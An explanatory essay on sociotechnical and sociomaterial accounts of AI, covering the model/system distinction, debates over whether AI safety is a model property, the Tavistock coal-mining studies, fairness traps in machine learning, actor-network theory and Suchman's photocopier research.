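# Sociotechnical and sociomaterial accounts of AI

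## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

Sociotechnical and sociomaterial accounts of AI are a family of views about what an AI system is and where its effects come from. People who hold them say that these effects come from the software together with everything it works through, including the staff who use it, their habits and rules, the institution that pays for it, and the forms and screens. They therefore want to study all of these together. Scholars developed much of the theory by studying coal mines, photocopiers and office software before anyone applied it to machine learning. A regulator who thinks that the danger comes from this whole arrangement, rather than from the model alone, will want to inspect the places where the model is used, such as hospitals, as well as test the model.

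Suppose a hospital buys a tool that flags patients at risk of sudden deterioration. The vendor has run the tool on old records and reports what share of the true cases it catches. At a board meeting, somebody asks whether the tool is safe. The vendor can partly answer that before anyone on the wards has switched it on, because a tool that misses half the dying patients is a bad tool anywhere. But the vendor's test doesn't cover what happens on the wards, where a flag is no help if nobody reads it and may do harm if it sends the only doctor on the floor to the wrong bed.

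Safety engineers would traditionally ask to see the ward. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety: engineers assess a system in its context of use, so for a self-driving car they ask about road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers who work on the most advanced AI models typically go "upstream" and ask what a model could do apart from any particular application, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. The vendor's answer to the hospital board's downstream question is closer to an upstream one.

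### Model, AI system, arrangement, practice

A *model* is the trained program alone. For a language model, that means its weights (the numbers set in training) and the architecture that determines how they combine. An *AI system* is the model together with the software, data, tools and interface that someone runs it with. In the hospital, the model turns a patient's readings into a risk score. The system also includes the feed from the patient records, the threshold above which a score triggers an alert, and the screen that shows the alert.

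*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) draws the line between the two roughly here. Sun and colleagues searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. The boundary between the two was often unclear. They trace much of the confusion to the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose wording fed into the European Union's AI Act. In 2022 the OECD described models as interacting with their environments. Sun and colleagues think this is a mistake, because a game-playing model produces probabilities for each possible move and another part of the system makes the move.

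The distinction between a model and the system built around it can matter in court. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material, and attributed the fault to the components they had built around the model.

The OECD's 2019 scheme leaves open where people belong in relation to an AI system. It divides the system into sensors, operational logic and actuators, and allows humans to serve as sensors or actuators. On that reading, a credit-scoring program and the bank employee who approves the loan together make up one AI system, which is probably not what most people have in mind. It seems better to keep "AI system" for the technical part and call the larger whole an *arrangement*, meaning the people, practices, rules, institutions and artefacts through which an AI system does anything. A *practice* is a recurrent, organised way of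 doing something, such as reading scans or reviewing code. One nurse ignoring one alert is not a practice, but a night shift always silencing alerts after midnight is, whether or not anybody wrote it down.

### Two older pictures

Sociotechnical writers reject two older views of technology. One is *technological determinism*, which Swer (2014) defines in *Determining technology* as the idea that technological development is the key force, or at least a key force, behind social change. A determinist would expect the hospital's wards to reorganise around the tool, with staff spending more time at screens and less at bedsides, whatever the managers had intended.

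*Instrumentalism* is the idea that a machine is neutral and that values enter only when somebody uses it. Feenberg (2003), in the undergraduate lecture *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, illustrated it with the American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." He thought most people assume this view without reflecting on it. In the hospital case, an instrumentalist would say that if patients come to harm, the staff used the tool badly.

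Feenberg sorted theories of technology by whether they hold that humans control its development and whether they hold that it is neutral between different ways of life. In his chart, determinists and instrumentalists agree that technology is neutral but disagree about whether humans control it. He illustrates the disagreement with Meiji Japan, whose government imported Western machinery, confident that it would serve Eastern goals. The machinery soon seemed to be eroding those goals, which appears to support determinism, but Japan stayed somewhat distinctive, and how distinctive is still disputed.

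Swer complicates this sorting by pointing out that some determinists care about technology precisely because they think it is *not* neutral. He also warns opponents of determinism that hardly anyone has ever held its strict form, which says that the present state of technology and the laws of nature allow only one social future. Refuting that form therefore achieves little. Determinists usually hold the looser view that technology shapes and limits what a society can become. A sociotechnical writer can accept much of this, and will mostly object that society also shapes technology.

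### Three claims of different strength

People make at least three different claims against these pictures, often in the same paragraph. The labels used here for the claims (weak, middle and strong) are not standard.

The *weak claim* is that setting changes a technology's effects. Almost nobody denies it. An instrumentalist would readily accept it, since different users put the same means to different ends.

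The *middle claim* is that the properties that matter, such as safety, belong to the arrangement. If so, "is this model safe?" is an incomplete question, like "is this ladder long enough?" The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended a version of this claim in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They used the example of a phishing email that asks a colleague to open a link before a deadline, as an ordinary email might. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model drafting the email has no access to, so they argued that a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

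They hedged the claim more than the title suggests. They made an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is bad regardless of what anyone does with it, so a model ought to refuse to produce it in every setting. They were also writing mainly about misuse, and thought the argument applied less strongly to many other failures, including accidents. The hospital is worried about accidents, so applying their conclusion there requires further argument.

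Cullen O'Keefe answered Narayanan and Kapoor two months later in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He means that the model is sometimes a sensible place to intervene, that sometimes the system or the context of deployment is, and that blanket statements either way do not help. This is sound advice, and Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves denied that work on models was useless. But where it is sensible to intervene does not determine what safety is a property of. A town can make a dangerous junction safer by requiring better brakes on cars, even though the danger came from the junction, the traffic and the cars together.

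The *strong claim* is that people and technologies have no fixed properties before they are related in practice. Orlikowski (2007), in *Sociomaterial Practices*, an essay on technology at work, wrote of the "constitutive entanglement" of the social and the material. "Constitutive" here means that the relation makes people and technologies what they are, which is a stronger claim than that they greatly affect each other while each keeps a character of its own. The view is called sociomateriality, after Orlikowski and Scott's *Sociomateriality* (2008).

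It is easy to slip from one claim to another. Chen and Metcalf make the middle claim in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a 2024 policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, when they say that a technology's real-world safety is always a product of both technical design and broader forces such as bureaucracy and human labour. A page later they reject the commonplace that technology and society influence each other "as if the two are distinct entities" and assert that the two are inextricable, which sounds like the strong claim. Yet they also want technical analysis to continue checking whether the code works and whether the system runs reliably in the laboratory. In a footnote they keep a distinction between questions before and after deployment, while conceding that scholars in their own field would call the laboratory sociotechnical as well. Their examples, including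 a hospital's sepsis alert, show outcomes that depended on staff as much as on software, which is enough to support the middle claim but adds no support for the strong one.

Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. A drug's effects vary with the setting, since it works better in patients who take it on time, but its toxicity may still be a fact about the compound. A bridge's safety at rush hour depends on the bridge, the traffic and the wind together, but the steel had its strength before the bridge carried any traffic.

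### Two invented clinics

The following example is invented, numbers included. Two clinics install the same model. Each has 100 patients who really are deteriorating, and in each the model flags 90 of them. In clinic A staff see 60% of the flags in time and treat half of the patients behind those. In clinic B they see 95% in time and treat 80%. Write *c* for the share of true cases the model catches, *s* for the share of flags that staff see in time and *t* for the share of those that they treat. Then

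patients helped = 100 × *c* × *s* × *t*

Clinic A helps 100 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27 patients. Clinic B helps 100 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 68.4, or about 68 patients. Clinic B helps about two and a half times as many patients with the same model.

This example strongly supports the weak claim and, at least for the property the board cares about, the middle claim. Nobody could work out 27 or 68 from the model alone. Clinic A would help 30 patients with a perfect model that catches all 100, while clinic B would help 38 with a poor one that catches 50. A buyer who compared the two models on the vendor's test would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

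The difference between A and B as described is due entirely to the clinic, because the model is the same. When the model and the clinic's habits both change, there is no single correct way to divide the improvement between them, because their effects multiply. Suppose clinic A had started with a weaker model that catches 60, and so helped 18 patients. Getting from 18 to 68 takes both a better model and better habits. If the model changes first, it adds 9 patients and the habits add about 41. If the habits change first, they add about 28 and the model adds about 23.

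The strong claim of entanglement is different from this, though the two may look alike. Every step of the arithmetic treated *c*, *s* and *t* as separate quantities. For example, we gave clinic A a new model and left its habits alone. Somebody who thinks that neither model nor staff has fixed properties outside their relation could accept that swap perhaps as a convenient fiction, but not as a description of what the things are. The calculation doesn't refute this view, because it assumes from the start that the view is wrong.

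Now suppose the catch rate of 90 in 100 can change. Nurses in clinic B learn that the tool uses breathing rate, so they measure it more often and enter it at once. With better records, the model catches 95 of 100, and the clinic helps 72. Nurses in clinic A are tired of alerts. False alarms, which the arithmetic leaves out, may well be why they miss so many flags. They put off entering readings until the end of the shift, so the model catches only 70, and the clinic helps 21. The model's weights have not changed, but the catch rate, which looked like a property of the model alone, now differs between the clinics because nurses changed how they record readings in response to the tool.

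Both of the older pictures have trouble explaining this. A neutral means should not have changed how nurses keep records when nobody chose to use it for that, and a machine that shapes its surroundings by its own logic should not have pushed two clinics in opposite directions.

A defender of the strong claim could say that this proves it, because the 90 always depended on both the model and somebody's way of keeping records, and even the count of 100 true cases depended on what somebody decided to count. The defender is right about this dependence. The catch rate is *c*(*w*, *D*), a function of the weights *w* and of the records *D* that a clinic produces. So the middle claim covers more than it first seemed to, including accuracy itself.

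But *w* is still in the formula, and it is the same file in both clinics. The alternative reading is that separate things feed back into each other. Monday's alerts change what the nurses write on Tuesday, and what they write changes Tuesday's alerts. We can tell the cause from the effect at each step, and if we couldn't, it would be hard to say what was feeding back into what. An engineer could copy the file, run it on each clinic's records and work out both catch rates in advance. If such predictions kept failing, that would count against the separate-things reading to some extent, although its defenders could always suspect a factor that nobody had measured. If the predictions succeed, a defender of the strong claim can still answer that a function from numbers to numbers is not yet a risk tool, and becomes one only on a ward where people treat its output as a warning. That may be right,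 but catch rates can't settle it, because the dispute is then about what a thing *is*, and the two sides can agree on every number in the example.

### The positions

Sociotechnical systems theorists, whose tradition began in British coal mining after the Second World War, hold that people should design work and machinery together, because improving only one can make the overall result worse. Actor-network theorists and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman treat agency, the capacity to act or make a difference, as something that people and things produce together. Orlikowski and Scott hold that a technology is what people and materials make of it in practice, with no fixed character apart from that. Realist critics reply that we can explain how people and artefacts change each other over time only if the two are distinct. Others describe AI as a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies,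 or as a normal one, like electricity, and expect institutions to determine much of what it does. Opponents of all these views argue that AI systems are becoming agents in their own right, with dispositions that they carry from one setting to the next.

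## Sociotechnical systems: designing work and machinery together

The word "sociotechnical" comes from studies of British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and organisations, began studying how pits organised their work. The state had just taken over the industry. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, that men were leaving for the factories, and that absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. Eric Trist, a psychologist, did the first study with Ken Bamforth, a former miner whom the Institute was training in industrial fieldwork.

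### What the longwall did to the old groups

Trist and Bamforth's 1951 study, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, describes how, before mechanization, two or three men worked a short stretch of coal by hand. They chose one another, each could do every job, and together they completed the whole task. They also set their own pace, so an older pair could aim to produce less. Trist and Bamforth called this *responsible autonomy*, meaning that the group was responsible for the whole task and decided how to do it, with little supervision.

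Mechanical cutters and conveyors made it possible to work a single coal face nearly 200 yards long, called a "longwall". One shift undercut the coal, another moved the conveyor forward and enlarged the tunnels, and a third, the fillers, shovelled the coal out. This took about forty men, most of whom did one task on one shift. A filler who found the coal badly cut could not raise the problem with the cutter, who had gone home hours earlier.

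The miners coped in ways that made matters worse. Some formed small cliques, some looked after themselves, many blamed the other shifts, and many stayed away from work. Trist and Bamforth attributed this to how managers had divided the work rather than to the men. The managers had borrowed their method from factories, where people can keep the surroundings steady while the product moves. Underground, the roof and floor also move, so a fixed sequence of single tasks works poorly.

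Bamforth had already found an exception. In the Haighmoor seam, at the Yorkshire colliery where he used to work, groups of miners were swapping roles and shifts and largely managing themselves. Absence was low and accidents were rare. The regional Coal Board feared that other pits would want the same arrangement, so it stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper. As a result, that paper, which founded the sociotechnical tradition, is mostly about what went wrong.

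In Chen and Metcalf's version of the story, told in their policy brief, a mine owner hires researchers, who find the remedy in the middle ground between people and machines. In Trist's account, the miners themselves proposed the new way of staffing the seam, with their union's support, and the researchers came across it later.

### Two ways of working the same kind of coalface

The better evidence came from the Durham coalfield. *Alternative Work Organizations*, in which Trist, Higgin and colleagues revised two chapters of their 1963 book on the Durham pits, compares two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the "conventional" face, managers had split 38 men into 14 groups, each paid separately for its own task. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed one team, rotated between jobs and shifts as they saw fit, and shared one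 pay packet equally.

| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed through accidents alone | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Weeks worked before losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Tons of coal per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Men on the conventional face spent 32% of their time on work outside the production cycle, mostly work that one group had made for another. The fillers left an average of 11% of the coal behind, and the pullers, who moved the conveyors, had to clear it before they could start. The pullers didn't much mind, because management paid them extra for it. On the composite face such work took less than 1% of the time, because men who left a mess left it for their own team, which got no extra pay for clearing it.

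The composite team's raw output was about 51% higher. But its coal was thicker and its haulage better, and once Trist and colleagues allowed for both, the advantage fell to about 22%. Trist later wrote of output 25% higher on a face "similar in every respect" except for how people organised the work, which simplifies the original findings. Trist and colleagues had warned that they were comparing one face of each kind, and that the best conventional faces probably outperformed the worst composite ones. They thought the comparison could establish the direction of the effect, but not its size. Pay also changed along with the organisation of work, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the shared pay packet from that of the rotation.

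They made a second, stricter comparison between two composite teams that worked side by side in the same pit, with the same machinery and pay agreement. The men on Panel 1 mostly kept to one job, while those on Panel 2 moved between jobs. Panel 2 got out 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, and its men missed 8% of shifts, compared with 10% on Panel 1. When the coal thinned and the work became heavier, one-day absences doubled on Panel 1 and hardly changed on Panel 2. Two teams is a very small sample, and the difference in output was only 20 or 30 tons a week. Even so, it is hard to attribute the difference in absences to the machinery or the geology.

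This is hard for a strict technological determinist to explain, since miners organised the same machinery in very different ways. It also supports the middle claim for output, since no engineer could have worked out 3.5 or 5.3 tons from the cutting machine.

### Joint optimisation and minimal specification

The Tavistock researchers first talked about finding the best match between people and equipment. In the 1960s Trist's colleague Fred Emery reworked this idea as *joint optimisation*, the principle that designers should choose the social and technical sides of work together, because optimising either one alone leaves the whole worse than it could be.

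An invented example shows when this is true. Machine P yields 4 tons per man with specialised gangs and 5 with composite teams. Machine Q yields 3 with specialised gangs and 6 with composite teams. An engineer who takes specialised gangs for granted will buy P. If a personnel manager then brings in composite teams, output rises to 5 tons per man, but they miss the 6 that Q would have yielded. Which machine is better depends on how the workers are organised. If composite teams had simply added a ton to either machine, the engineer and the personnel manager could have made their choices separately and still found the best combination.

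So joint optimisation requires more than both sides mattering. Clinics A and B, the invented pair above, got very different results from one model, but as long as the catch rate stayed fixed, a better model helped more patients in either clinic. The buyer could therefore pick the best model without considering the clinic's habits. That stops working if, for example, the more accurate model needs records that one clinic's nurses have no time to keep. The Durham comparisons don't quite test joint optimisation in this sense, because they held the cutting machinery constant. They show that how people organise the work matters a good deal, but not whether a different machine would have suited a different team.

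Albert Cherns, another Tavistock associate, turned the tradition into advice for designers in 1976. According to STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD*, he distilled nine principles from the writings of Trist, Emery and others, the first being that people should have a say in designing the jobs they will do. The best known is *minimal critical specification*. *Socio-technical Design* restates it as a rule that designers should specify what is absolutely essential and no more. A hospital might follow this by requiring somebody to examine each flagged patient within thirty minutes and letting each ward decide who, because the ward's staff, unlike the designer, know who is free at three in the morning. The drawback is that staff may use this discretion badly, and an inspector has less to check.

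The Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results but did little with them, as it was busy closing uneconomic pits. Elsewhere, too, self-managing groups often failed to last or spread. Trist's research centre looked at 90 work teams that had existed at some time over ten years in one very large organisation, and found two still going. Layoffs and a lack of support from the rest of the organisation were main causes. The group method did well at a textile company in Ahmedabad, but other mills never took it up. The local union leader told Trist that their owners did not want to share power.

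In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, Allsop and Wray found that the autonomy of British mining groups survived new pay systems and several new technologies, and finally disappeared when managers imposed full automation with surveillance of the miners. This is perhaps the best case for moderate determinism, because the miners could choose how to work the longwall, but later equipment left them much less choice.

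### Five traps for computer scientists

Management scholars took up the idea first, then researchers on human-computer interaction, and later sociologists of science, who dropped the hyphen from "socio-technical". In 2019 Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues, a group from law, computer science and the social sciences, brought it to machine learning researchers who were trying to make algorithms fair. Their paper, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, is about abstraction, the programmer's habit of treating part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Programmers could hardly work without abstraction, but Selbst and colleagues argued that researchers who define fairness as a property of the box fall into five traps.

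The *framing trap* is failing to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. Suppose a court uses a program to score how likely defendants are to offend again, and the scores are equally accurate for two ethnic groups. If judges overrule low scores more often for one group, that group will spend more time in jail. A researcher who checked only the scores would report that the system was fair.

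Programmers like reusable code, which leads them into the *portability trap* of moving a tool to a new setting without seeing that what worked in the old one may mislead or do harm there. A program that predicts who will miss a court date might work well in a city with good buses. In a rural county, people may miss court because they live sixty miles away and have no car, and the same score may then mark poor people as unreliable.

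The *formalism trap* is the mistake of thinking that a formula can capture everything people mean by "fair". Imagine a program that assesses two groups of 100 defendants, with 50 future reoffenders in one and 20 in the other. In both groups it flags 80% of the future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend, or 20%, and 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. When reoffending rates differ, an imperfect program can't equalise all three figures. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica had a similar argument with the maker of COMPAS, a score used in American courts. ProPublica objected to the unequal rates of false alarms, and the company replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups. Both standards could not be met at once, but the arithmetic can't settle who was right. People may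 also care about things that none of these figures measure, such as whether a defendant can challenge the score.

A tool also changes the place it enters, and designers who overlook this fall into the *ripple effect trap*. Chen and Metcalf describe Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University Hospital that helps staff spot sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program altered workflows and hierarchies and broke some unspoken rules. Its designers had thought hard about physicians' authority to diagnose but had not expected nurses and technicians to do most of the work of dealing with the program. The staff repaired the disruptions and made the program useful.

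The last trap, *solutionism*, is failing to see that the best answer may involve no new technology. In 2016 American lawmakers tried to cut fraud and waste by requiring home care workers paid through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and logs what they do. Chen and Metcalf report that the app fitted the job poorly, because much of care work does not divide into tasks that can be logged, and that workers felt watched and sometimes treated like criminals. Fixing the app's bugs would not have solved these problems. They think the lawmakers should have asked whether the job needed surveillance at all.

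A computer scientist could fairly answer that every useful model leaves something out. Researchers can accept that and still use the traps to find what is missing, without accepting the strong claim. They can then add some of it to the model. For example, a team that studies bail can collect data on judges' decisions as well as on scores.

### The policy version

Chen and Metcalf turn the approach into three questions for lawmakers: what other systems surround the technology, what problem it can actually solve, and who holds power over whom. Trist had already run into the third question in Yorkshire and heard about it in Ahmedabad. In the brief's example, OpenAI needed people to label toxic text so that its chatbot would produce less of it. It hired a contractor whose poorly paid workers in Kenya read accounts of sexual abuse and violence. A test of the finished model would have shown the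 improvement in its text but not the conditions of this work.

The brief's main conclusion is that developers remain responsible for a product after they release it. Legislators have not always wanted to go that far. Chen and Metcalf note that during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, a proposal in the European Parliament would have required standards to take account of "sociotechnical aspects". The proposal failed, and the final text concentrates on technical standards.

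The brief separates questions for before deployment from questions for after it. Some scholars call the laboratory sociotechnical too, and they have a point, because people there choose the test cases, label the right answers and decide what score counts as a pass. The brief's distinction is therefore between two sociotechnical arrangements, one with engineers and test data and the other with nurses and patients, rather than between a purely technical place and a social one.

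The line is useful because some of what engineers learn in the first arrangement still holds in the second. If the code crashes on every record with a missing value, it will do so on the ward. Chen and Metcalf rely on this when they ask for laboratory tests, so they treat the software as keeping at least some of its properties when it moves. That fits the weak and middle claims but is hard to reconcile with the strong one.

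### Two systems, or one word for everything

Trist wrote that the technical and social systems are "independent of each other" in the sense that the technical system follows the laws of natural science and the social system follows those of the human sciences. Each needs the other to get any work done. Critics object that this account assumes two distinct systems, when in a real workplace it is often hard to say where one stops and the other starts. Scholars of sociomateriality go further and hold that the two are inseparable in practice.

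In the Durham study, the poor haulage at the conventional face is hard to classify as either technical or social. The face reached 67% of its potential, or 78% after allowing for the haulage. That allowance makes sense if the haulage was a technical condition that the team had to put up with. But it was poor partly because managers kept taking men off maintenance to rescue faces that had fallen behind, and the faces fell behind largely because of how managers had organised the teams. Many features of AI systems are similarly hard to classify. For example, the threshold at which a hospital's tool raises an alert is both a number in the code and a decision about how many false alarms nurses must put up with.

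Joint optimisation may not require classing every object as either social or technical, though the objection is right that nobody can do so. An engineer can work out from old records how many more alerts a lower threshold would produce, but finding out who is allowed to lower it means learning how the hospital runs. These are distinct questions even though they concern the same threshold. Where the division between social and technical was unclear, Trist and colleagues gave both figures and explained why they differed, which seems to be about the best anyone could do.

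Another complaint is that the word "sociotechnical" has lost its meaning, and Chen and Metcalf largely agree. Government documents use it without defining it, or define it as the interaction of technology and society, a definition they call accurate but banal. Companies apply it to all sorts of research. Chen and Metcalf also suggest that some technologists use it to dismiss social difficulties as outside engineers' responsibility, which is the opposite of its original purpose.

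Emery wanted to reserve the term "sociotechnical" for organisations that depend directly on equipment and materials for what they produce, such as mines, and not for those whose main purpose is to maintain or change people's values. But its use broadened early, and by 1981 Trist was also applying it to the mass media and to buildings.

Chen and Metcalf reply that the approach is a method for observing how technologies work in context, not a synonym for "messy" or "good". That distinction helps only if the method can produce findings its user did not expect. The Durham researchers met this standard. They named the features they thought mattered, such as separate pay and single-task jobs, and predicted that the composite face would outperform the conventional one and that a composite face with some conventional features would do worse than one without them. Either prediction could have been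 wrong. A company that calls its chatbot sociotechnical and then tests only the model has made no such prediction. A hospital would make one by saying that a sepsis alert will fail on wards where only the physicians have been trained. It could test this within a few months by training the nurses on half of those wards.

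## Actor-network theory and Suchman: agency produced between people and things

Actor-network theorists study people and things together from the start, whereas Trist first divided a coal mine into a technical system and a social one and then studied how the two fitted together. The French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour laid the basis of the approach in a 1981 essay. In the theory, an *actor* is anything that changes what others do, such as a person, a shellfish or a hinge, and its proponents trace how actors come to depend on one another. The "network" is this web of dependence, which somebody has to build and which can fall apart.

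### Scallops and fishermen

*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) presents the theory's best-known case. It follows three marine researchers who tried to halt the decline of scallops in St Brieuc Bay, Brittany, in the 1970s. In Japan they had seen people raise scallops by hanging collectors in the sea. The larvae anchored themselves to the collectors and grew there, safe from predators. The Breton scallop was a different species, and nobody knew whether its larvae would anchor too.

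Next, the researchers got others to take up roles in their project, and so came to speak for them. Callon calls this *translation* and divides it into four overlapping stages. In the first, *problematisation*, the researchers defined who the others were and what each needed. The fishermen needed to protect their future income, other scientists needed knowledge about scallops, and the scallops needed to survive. According to the researchers, all of this depended on whether the larvae anchor. That made their research an *obligatory passage point*, something the others had to go through to get what they wanted.

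The second stage, *interessement*, means holding others in these roles and cutting their ties to anything that might pull them away. The researchers hung fine net bags on towlines to keep the larvae out of reach of starfish and dredges. They used meetings and graphs of the falling stock with the fishermen's representatives. In *enrolment*, the others take up their roles. Enrolling the larvae took the most work. They anchored better where the tide was weak, and grew slowly on straw collectors. Other scientists accepted the results on condition that the researchers credited earlier work, and the fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

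In the last stage, *mobilisation*, a few come to stand for many. The researchers counted the hundred or so larvae that had anchored, turned the counts into tables and curves, and presented these at Brest in November 1974. After that, the researchers could speak for all the scallops in the bay. Callon compares the count to the election of a few delegates who speak for all the fishermen. A vendor who shows a hospital board results from old records similarly uses past patients to stand in for future ones.

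When the researchers repeated the experiment in later years, the collectors stayed empty. One Christmas Eve, fishermen dredged up the first year's scallops, which had been growing in a protected part of the bay. The researchers' laboratory director and funders began to doubt the project. The three men had been influential only as long as the larvae, nets, delegates and fishermen all played their parts. Their influence therefore belonged to the arrangement, so the middle claim applies to power as well.

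### What symmetry means

Callon followed a rule he called *generalised symmetry*. The sociologist David Bloor had already asked his colleagues to explain true and false scientific beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Callon extended this principle to people and things. An analyst must describe both in the same vocabulary, on the technical and the social sides of a story alike. Callon thought the analyst was free to choose that vocabulary, and claimed no special validity for his own.

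This is a rule about description. Using the same terms for scallops and fishermen does not imply that they are alike or that scallops have intentions, just as a mine's accountant can record wages and pit props in the same currency without implying that miners and props are alike. Callon warned readers in a note not to take his phrases as anthropomorphism. Scallops might behave as they do because of their genes or a divine scheme, and for his purposes it did not matter which.

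The rule stops an analyst from deciding too early that the fishermen failed out of greed and the nets failed because of the weather. But it also leads Callon to use "dissidence" for both the empty collectors and the Christmas Eve raid, although the researchers responded to them differently. They altered the collectors for the scallops and ran an education campaign for the fishermen. Anyone who wants to repair an arrangement, and not just describe it, will need to know which parts of it, like the fishermen, can respond to reasons.

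### Hinges, porters and door-closers

*Where Are the Missing Masses* (Latour, 1992) applies the approach to ordinary objects. It starts from a notice on a door in Paris, which announced that the automatic door-closer was on strike and asked people to keep the door closed. To explain what a door does, Latour first considers the hinge, which lets visitors push the door instead of knocking a hole in the wall and rebuilding it behind them. He calls this handing over of work *delegation*, and suggests measuring it by imagining what other people or things would have to do if the object were not there.

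Visitors may not shut a hinged door after them. The building's managers could try to train every visitor, pay a porter, who may leave the door unattended, or fit a strong spring. A spring is always there to close the door, but it slams it, so people have to get through quickly. Regular visitors learn to do this, but strangers get bloody noses. Latour uses the word *prescription* for the behaviour that a device requires of people. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but opening the door then takes a little extra effort, and a small child may not be strong enough.

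Suppose a hospital's alert replaces a nurse who used to check every patient each hour. By Latour's test, the alert does the work of the hourly round. It also prescribes behavior to staff, who must now enter readings on time. If nobody enters a patient's readings, that patient in effect goes unchecked. A manager who counted only the nursing hours saved would miss this new dependence on staff entering readings.

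None of this requires the strong claim. Latour's story of the bloody noses depends on the door's spring already being stiff before anybody walks through.

### The gun and the gunman

Latour is bolder in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope* (1999), where he discusses two American slogans about guns. Gun control supporters say that guns kill people, which suggests that a gun can turn a good citizen into a killer. The gun lobby answers that people kill people, the slogan Feenberg used to illustrate instrumentalism. Latour admits that he is caricaturing both sides, but he thinks both make the mistake of starting with a person and a gun whose characters are already fixed.

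Latour imagines an angry man who picks up a gun to get revenge. The man may carry out his original plan, with the gun as his tool, or the gun's function may take over. Latour thinks a third outcome is more common, in which a new goal appears. The man wanted only to injure someone, but with a gun in his hand he wants to kill. The actor is now the man and the gun together, which Latour calls "a citizen-gun, a gun-citizen". The gun has changed as well, from an object in a drawer to a weapon pointed at someone.

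Latour's argument combines two claims. The first is that action belongs to a combination of people and things. Latour says that B-52 bombers do not fly and that the US Air Force does, because flying takes runways and planes as well as pilots. This is the middle claim applied to action, and it is plausible. The second is the strong claim, that neither the man nor the gun has any essence apart from such combinations. The shooting supports this claim much less, since the gun had the same calibre when it was still in the drawer. A researcher could investigate whether guns change people's goals by comparing quarrels in which a gun was within reach with similar quarrels in which none was, but would have to distinguish the people from the guns to do so. Latour gives no such evidence.

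He concludes that responsibility for the killing must be shared among everything that took part. That worries many readers. The political theorist Langdon Winner complained that scholars of this kind said little about who gains and loses from a technology.

### Who can speak for a scallop

Other sociologists of science objected that symmetry gave scientists too much authority. In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) compared their colleagues to children daring each other to run across a busy road, with each new school more reckless than the last. Earlier sociologists had tried to explain scientific agreement by factors such as scientists' training and interests, without taking scientists' word about nature. But if scallops are among the causes, somebody has to say what the scallops did, and sociologists are poorly qualified to do so. They can do the marine biology themselves,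 probably badly, or they can repeat what marine biologists report, which gives back to scientists the authority that sociology had set out to question.

Callon's own text offers some support for this. He states as fact that starfish, hard winters and dredging had reduced the stock at Brest. He lets the researchers' statements about the two species stand because nobody contradicted them. He is more careful about the empty collectors, attributing the talk of currents and predators to the researchers, but he also writes that the larvae "refuse" to enter. An empty collector does not show whether larvae let go, died or never arrived, and only a biologist could find out.

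Callon and Latour replied in the same volume that their critics saw only two options, explaining science by nature or explaining it by society. They wanted to explain how people come to settled views about both. The analyst therefore studies the biologists' claims too, recording who accepted them, when, and on what conditions. Callon had done this with the claim that the larvae anchor, which he followed from a guess to an accepted result and back into doubt.

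This answer works well while the scientists disagree, because the analyst can report the disagreement. It works less well for the settled facts that an analyst needs just to tell the story. Fuller (2020) was impatient with the whole debate, which he thought was only about different ways of extending a common past.

The objection has practical consequences for AI, because a sociologist who writes that a model flagged a patient for rapid breathing is often repeating what the developers said. If the vendor gives her access, she can test the claim by changing the breathing rate in the record and running the model again, which nobody could do with a wild scallop. But running the test makes her partly an engineer, which is roughly what Collins and Yearley said would happen.

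### Two people and a photocopier

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, reached a related view by watching people struggle with a large photocopier. Her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), became a book of the same name in 1987. The photocopier had an "expert help system", a program intended to guide people through jobs such as making two-sided copies of a bound document. Users first described the job. The program then selected a plan and displayed instructions one at a time, treating whatever the users did next as a step in that plan.

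Suchman filmed first-time users working in pairs. Her transcripts separated the user actions the machine could detect from those it could not, and set both beside what the machine displayed and the designers' reasons for displaying it. The machine could detect little of what the users did. It registered changes in its own state, such as a raised cover or a pressed button, but not the users reading instructions aloud, pointing at parts, and arguing about which part an instruction meant. A colleague standing beside them could have followed all of this and corrected their mistakes.

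Users sometimes took a repeated instruction as a sign that they had made a mistake. The designers might mean that users should do the same with the next page, but between people a repeated request usually means that the first response was wrong, so users started undoing work that was fine. At other times users did make a mistake, but it left the machine in a state that fitted the plan. The next instruction then appeared as usual, and the error surfaced several steps later, when it was hard to trace. *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Women of IxD's online profile of Suchman, gives a simpler example in which, after a paper jam, a copier displays an instruction to reload every page in order, while the user knows that only the last page needs copying again.

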